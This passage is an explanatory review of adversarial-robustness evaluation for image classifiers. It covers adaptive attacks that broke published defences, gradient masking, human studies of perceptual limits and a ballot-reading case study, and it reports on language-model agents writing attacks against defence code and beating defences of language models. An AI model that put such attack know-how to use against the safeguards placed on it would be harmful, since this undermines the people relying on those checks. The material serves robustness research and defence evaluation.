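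Fort also argues that some of the remaining successful attacks are not really errors. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two attacked photographs and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a change of 8/255 really alters what a picture shows, the model's new answer is correct. But we can't tell from two chosen pictures how often this happens, and a short list of answers makes it easier to agree with the model.

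### Thirteen defences and the limits of automation

AutoAttack failed here in the kind of case that Tramèr and colleagues had warned about in 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and substantially weakened all of them, including the odds test and k-winners-take-all. Almost all of these defences had already faced adaptive attacks from their own inventors, unlike most defences from 2017.

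Those attacks failed for several reasons. Inventors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Some used a loss that could reach its best possible value without the attack succeeding, so even a perfect search could have failed. Others attacked every part of a complicated defence when only one or two parts mattered. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. The defences' inventors accepted the results in every case but one, where they didn't reply to the first message.

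No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But they also stressed that every technique they used was already well known. Zhang and colleagues say the same of their attack on ensemble everything everywhere, and that breaking defences mainly requires applying known techniques rigorously. Described this way, breaking defences sounds like a search that a computer could do.

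Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They broke known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the best combination for each defence. On 10 of 24 models, the search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. This kind of search can only combine the parts it is given, so it can't find an attack that needs a new one.

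Language models can in principle read a defence's code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well models did this in March 2025. From 612,495 research papers, they selected 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. They got the code from only 46 of these to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack had to deliver 1,000 altered images within a fixed budget, and a defence counted as broken if its accuracy on those images fell below half its accuracy on unmodified ones.

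| Attacker | Real defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4, July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined, July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The criterion for a break is lenient, and ensemble everything everywhere already met it at 32.6%, well before the final stage of the re-test.

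The failures reflect old software as well as the robustness of the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13, and its full attack broke 11. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 31% of the other 35.

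Gradient masking was a more fundamental obstacle. When a gradient existed but gave the attack no useful direction, the agent never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues thought finding such fixes needed human judgement, and this part of the work mattered most against CrossMax. Giving the agents the published paper that had broken a defence didn't help much. A defence that survived one of these agents had therefore passed a weak test, though a cheap one, at $0.51 to $3.74 per attempt.

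These results come from models that are now more than a year old, and later work on language models suggests that newer agents could do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve language-model defences and reached success rates mostly above 90%, while the original tests had reported rates near zero. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that language-model agents had devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Those algorithms target language models, so they don't show that an agent could have broken CrossMax, but they do show that agents can improve on published attack methods as well as choose among known parts.

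## How much change still counts as visually similar

Sharma and Chen's rule is to attack at the greatest strength that leaves the inputs visually similar, so testers need a way to tell when inputs stop looking similar. Nearly all the tests so far used a distance limit. Athalye and colleagues state the underlying assumption that two images with a small distortion between them "will appear visually identical". Experiments with human viewers show that this assumption can fail at limits researchers have used. Distance limits can also reject changes that hardly anyone would notice.

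### Why pixel distances misjudge similarity

Researchers use $L$-type distances mainly because they are easy to compute and to build into an attack. The choice among them is partly convention. Goodfellow and colleagues picked $L_\infty$ in 2014 because digital sensors round off very small differences in brightness. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this a "reasonable but arbitrary choice", since the number of pixels affected also influences how large a change looks to a person.

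A slight shift or rotation hardly alters how a photograph looks, but it moves every edge onto different pixels. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, show 32-by-32-pixel images of a dog and a horse that look much the same after such a change, yet a network mistook the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the $L_2$ distance from the original was at least 15.8. By comparison, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.7. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), even networks hardened against $L_\infty$ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

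The opposite error is easy to find among handwritten digits. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images that show different digits, and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in $L_2$. Adding grey noise that changes every pixel by 0.3 moves an image 8.4 in $L_2$, so by this measure the 7 is much closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. $L_\infty$ distinguishes this pair better, because at least one pixel differs between the two digits by almost the full range.

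### What people see in altered images

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in total, one each for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. For $L_0$, a member of the team made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 pixels per digit. For the other two distances, an attack kept the distance fixed and either raised or lowered the image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a score meant to approximate perceived quality. These are the average shares of correct labels:

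| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$ of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column shows how much damage the limits permit, but Sharif and colleagues stress that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may still have looked fine. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack probably falls between the last two columns, since it tries neither to preserve SSIM nor to reduce it.

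Both CIFAR-10 limits are looser than 8/255, the usual limit today. A change of 0.1 is about 25/255, and an $L_2$ distance of 6, spread evenly, is about 28 brightness levels per colour value. The studies therefore provide little evidence about changes of 8/255, but they are relevant to Sharma and Chen's images. At κ = 70, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner and EAD examples on CIFAR-10 had average $L_2$ distances below 3, less than half the distance at which people still named 89% of the objects. Most viewers could probably name the objects in those images too, although the largest changes to single values were well above 0.1.

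Asking people to name the object is a weak test of visual similarity, though, because a viewer may see at once that someone has tampered with a picture of a truck and still call it a truck. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether people still gave the image its original label, and that for some attacks it matters more whether people notice anything odd.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could change the digit that people see in an MNIST image while staying within the limits that defence papers commonly use. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest match and used it to alter the test digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced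 the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of its labels were the same new digit.

| Limit | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a limit of 0.3, which is central to the dispute over feature squeezing on MNIST, at least a fifth of digits can turn into other digits. A classifier that kept the original label on those images would be wrong, but a standard test would count it as robust.

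One network in the study was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. As the proof suggested, it gave 96% of the program's 0.4 examples their original label. But its answers matched people's labels on only 63% of those examples, and on 12% of the ones altered by hand. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and those trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on the digits that had changed. Setting the limit too high can therefore reward a defence for ignoring what the picture shows.

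The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is far smaller, but attacks within it can still change an image's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that it misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

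By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Of these, 61% no longer showed any clear object. In the other 39%, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, close to the ceiling they predict for networks with unlimited training. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that people would label all the other 7,371 images correctly and because the three raters were members of the research team. The attack also did not cause every mistake. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals.

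Whether a change of 8/255 alters what people see also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when people had little time to look, while attacks on robust networks could fool them even with more time. This is probably because meaningless noise no longer works on a robust network, so the attacker has to add features of another object.

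Invalid images therefore matter most for the best defences, and they cannot explain why most of the earlier defences failed. Fort may be right that an attack sometimes really turns one object into another, but if this happens in about 7% of pictures, it explains very little of the fall to 11.3% for ensemble everything everywhere.

### Perceptual distances and human judges

SSIM, a measure meant to follow human vision more closely, also gives low scores to some pairs of images that look alike and high scores to some that don't. Sharif and colleagues found that the horse and its slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36 out of 1. A portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait and a copy with uniform noise added.

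LPIPS, which Kassis and colleagues used to limit their low-frequency attacks on diffusion purifiers, compares images using the internal features of a vision network. That should help with changes that affect many pixels but little of the content. However, Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because researchers often use network features to approximate perceptual distance. Features that can move a long way when people see no change might also hardly move when people do see one. An attack optimised under an LPIPS limit could exploit such errors, so people still need to look at the images it produces.

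Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance is, in general, as hard as solving the recognition task itself. A perfect distance would always place an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled picture of each digit, anyone could classify a new digit perfectly by finding the nearest of the ten pictures.

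A tester only needs to know that changes below some limit don't change an image's correct label, which doesn't require a measure that can compare two unrelated photographs of cats. However, a limit small enough to be safe for every image will exclude many harmless changes to most of them. Sharif and colleagues suggest getting around this by setting a separate limit for each image, but they know of no automatic method for doing so.

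People can also judge similarity during the attack. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaces the distance with human judgements and reports that the search needs only a few rounds of them. This is practical for a small set of images, but it would be slow for the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. A faster compromise is to run the attack with an ordinary distance and have people who took no part in the research label a random sample of the results.

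### An unlimited budget as a check on the attack

A budget far too large to keep images visually similar is still useful for checking whether an attack works. If the budget is 255/255 per pixel, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a good attack should reduce accuracy to zero unless the attacker controls only part of the input.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* shows how much this check can uncover. Its subject is software that decides whether a voter has filled in a small oval, or bubble, on a ballot. Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues trained several classifiers on images of 40 by 50 pixels and attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. One classifier, ResNet-20, had been over 99.9% accurate on unaltered bubbles. This was its accuracy under four attacks, the second of which covers both PGD and MIM, a version of PGD with momentum:

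| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1% | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| PGD and MIM | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD, ordinary loss | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| APGD, logit loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows all fail the check. A tester who ran only PGD or MIM at 8/255 would have concluded that the classifier had some robustness, when it has none even at 4/255. In the third row, accuracy also rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows, which is a second warning. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy could never rise if the search were perfect.

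The cause was the same rounding to zero that had protected defensive distillation, although these classifiers had no defence. For one bubble, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax should give the losing class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the software rounded this to zero, so the gradient of the ordinary loss was also zero. Mahmood and colleagues fixed the problem by using the gap between the two logits as the loss. This gap is the numerator of the DLR loss, which they couldn't use in full because it needs a third class.

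Passing the check doesn't prove that an attack is strong at small budgets, because even a poor search may find a misclassified input when the budget is large. Against another classifier, Twins, APGD with the ordinary loss reduced accuracy to zero from 8/255 upwards, so it passed. At 4/255, it left accuracy at 24.3%, while the logit loss reduced it to 1.1%.

An error at 255/255 is not evidence that a classifier is insecure, because at that budget the attack may simply fill in an empty bubble, and a machine that then counts a vote is working properly. Evaluators still have to judge a defence by changes within its stated limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that without such a limit, a defence's claims are often either impossible to refute or trivially false. Because the judgement depends on that limit, the bug in the re-test of ensemble everything everywhere mattered, even though the defence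 also failed after the correction.

### Curves of accuracy against budget

For each image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, with $r(x) = 0$ if it is wrong already. The robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images that need a larger change:

$$A(\epsilon) = \Pr\big[r(x) > \epsilon\big]$$

The curve starts at the accuracy on unmodified images and can only fall. Carlini and colleagues describe two common ways to define robustness, one by performance at a fixed budget and one by the average or median size of the smallest successful change. The curve contains both. Its height at 8/255 is the accuracy at that budget, the median smallest change is the budget at which it passes 50%, and the average is the area underneath:

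$$\int_0^\infty A(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\big]$$

A single point on the curve can hide large differences, as four of the ballot classifiers show under APGD with the logit loss:

| Classifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
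| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 9.2% | 0% |

At 8/255, two of the four defences still read every bubble correctly and one gets only half of them right. All four look equally robust at 16/255, and at 32/255 their ranking is quite different from the one at 8/255.

Accuracy stays at 50% for long stretches because the attack works almost only on empty bubbles. At 16/255, the classifiers read every empty bubble as filled, but almost none of the filled ones as empty. The attacker in this study is a dishonest ballot printer, who can only alter bubbles before voters fill them in. Against that attacker, all four classifiers have zero accuracy at 16/255, so it helps to draw a separate curve for each kind of error.

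A measured accuracy curve is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower any point on it. When a weak attack produces a curve that rises as the budget grows, the tester can at least count each image as broken at every budget above the smallest one where the attack succeeded. For ResNet-20 under APGD with the ordinary loss, this correction alone would have cut the reported accuracy at 255/255 from 64.4% to at most 16.8%.

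### Attackers who need not keep the image similar

All these limits assume that an attacker wants the altered image to resemble a particular original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers seldom have this problem. They distinguish five cases by what the attacker may submit:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit |
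|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered visibly as long as it still shows the same thing |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a genuine input |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content, such as any picture of a cat |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all |

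Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers want the streamer to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording filmed off a television screen. People already use such tricks, and a limit of 8/255 excludes all of them. Someone who posts intimate images to harass a person can also alter them visibly to evade an automatic filter, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

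Gilmer and colleagues looked for a case that fits the strictest row but "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability", as quoted in the online summary *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks*. Other attackers have simpler options, such as the guess-and-check attack listed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which the attacker tries ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong.

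By this classification, the two sides in the MNIST dispute had different attackers in mind. "Visually similar" could mean that a change is indistinguishable or only that it preserves the content. EAD's digits, with a few pixels turned almost white, would fail the first standard, but most would probably meet the second.

The ballot study, published seven years later, comes closer to the missing example. An altered bubble must still look empty to voters and officials, who can compare it with the other bubbles on the page. Mahmood and colleagues inspected the printouts themselves and judged changes of up to 16/255 unnoticeable. When empty bubbles altered at that level were printed and scanned, the linear classifier read all of them as votes and CaiT misread 86%, while VGG-16 and the small convolutional network misread none. Mahmood and colleagues also estimate that an attack that works only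 10% of the time could shift the reported margin of a race by 2.5 points if many voters leave that race blank. A robust accuracy of 90%, which would be a record on CIFAR-10, could therefore be far too low for counting votes. The threat is still hypothetical because no real voting machines use these classifiers.

Carlini and colleagues, who include one of Gilmer's co-authors, accept much of the objection. They call the usual distance limits "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend them because a fixed limit gives every defence the same well-defined task, which makes results comparable. The limits are also useful for ruling defences out. Robustness within the limit doesn't imply robustness against a pirate who crops the video, but a classifier that fails when each pixel changes by 8/255 will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. This argument is weaker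 where the limit is so large that an attack can change what the picture shows, as with some MNIST digits at 0.3, because the classifier's supposed mistake may then be the right answer.

Some researchers study small changes for reasons other than stopping attackers. Carlini and colleagues also want to know how a system behaves in the worst case and how far machine vision still is from human vision. Gilmer and colleagues agree that this work is valuable, as long as researchers don't present it as security. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019), they write that errors found this way "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible".
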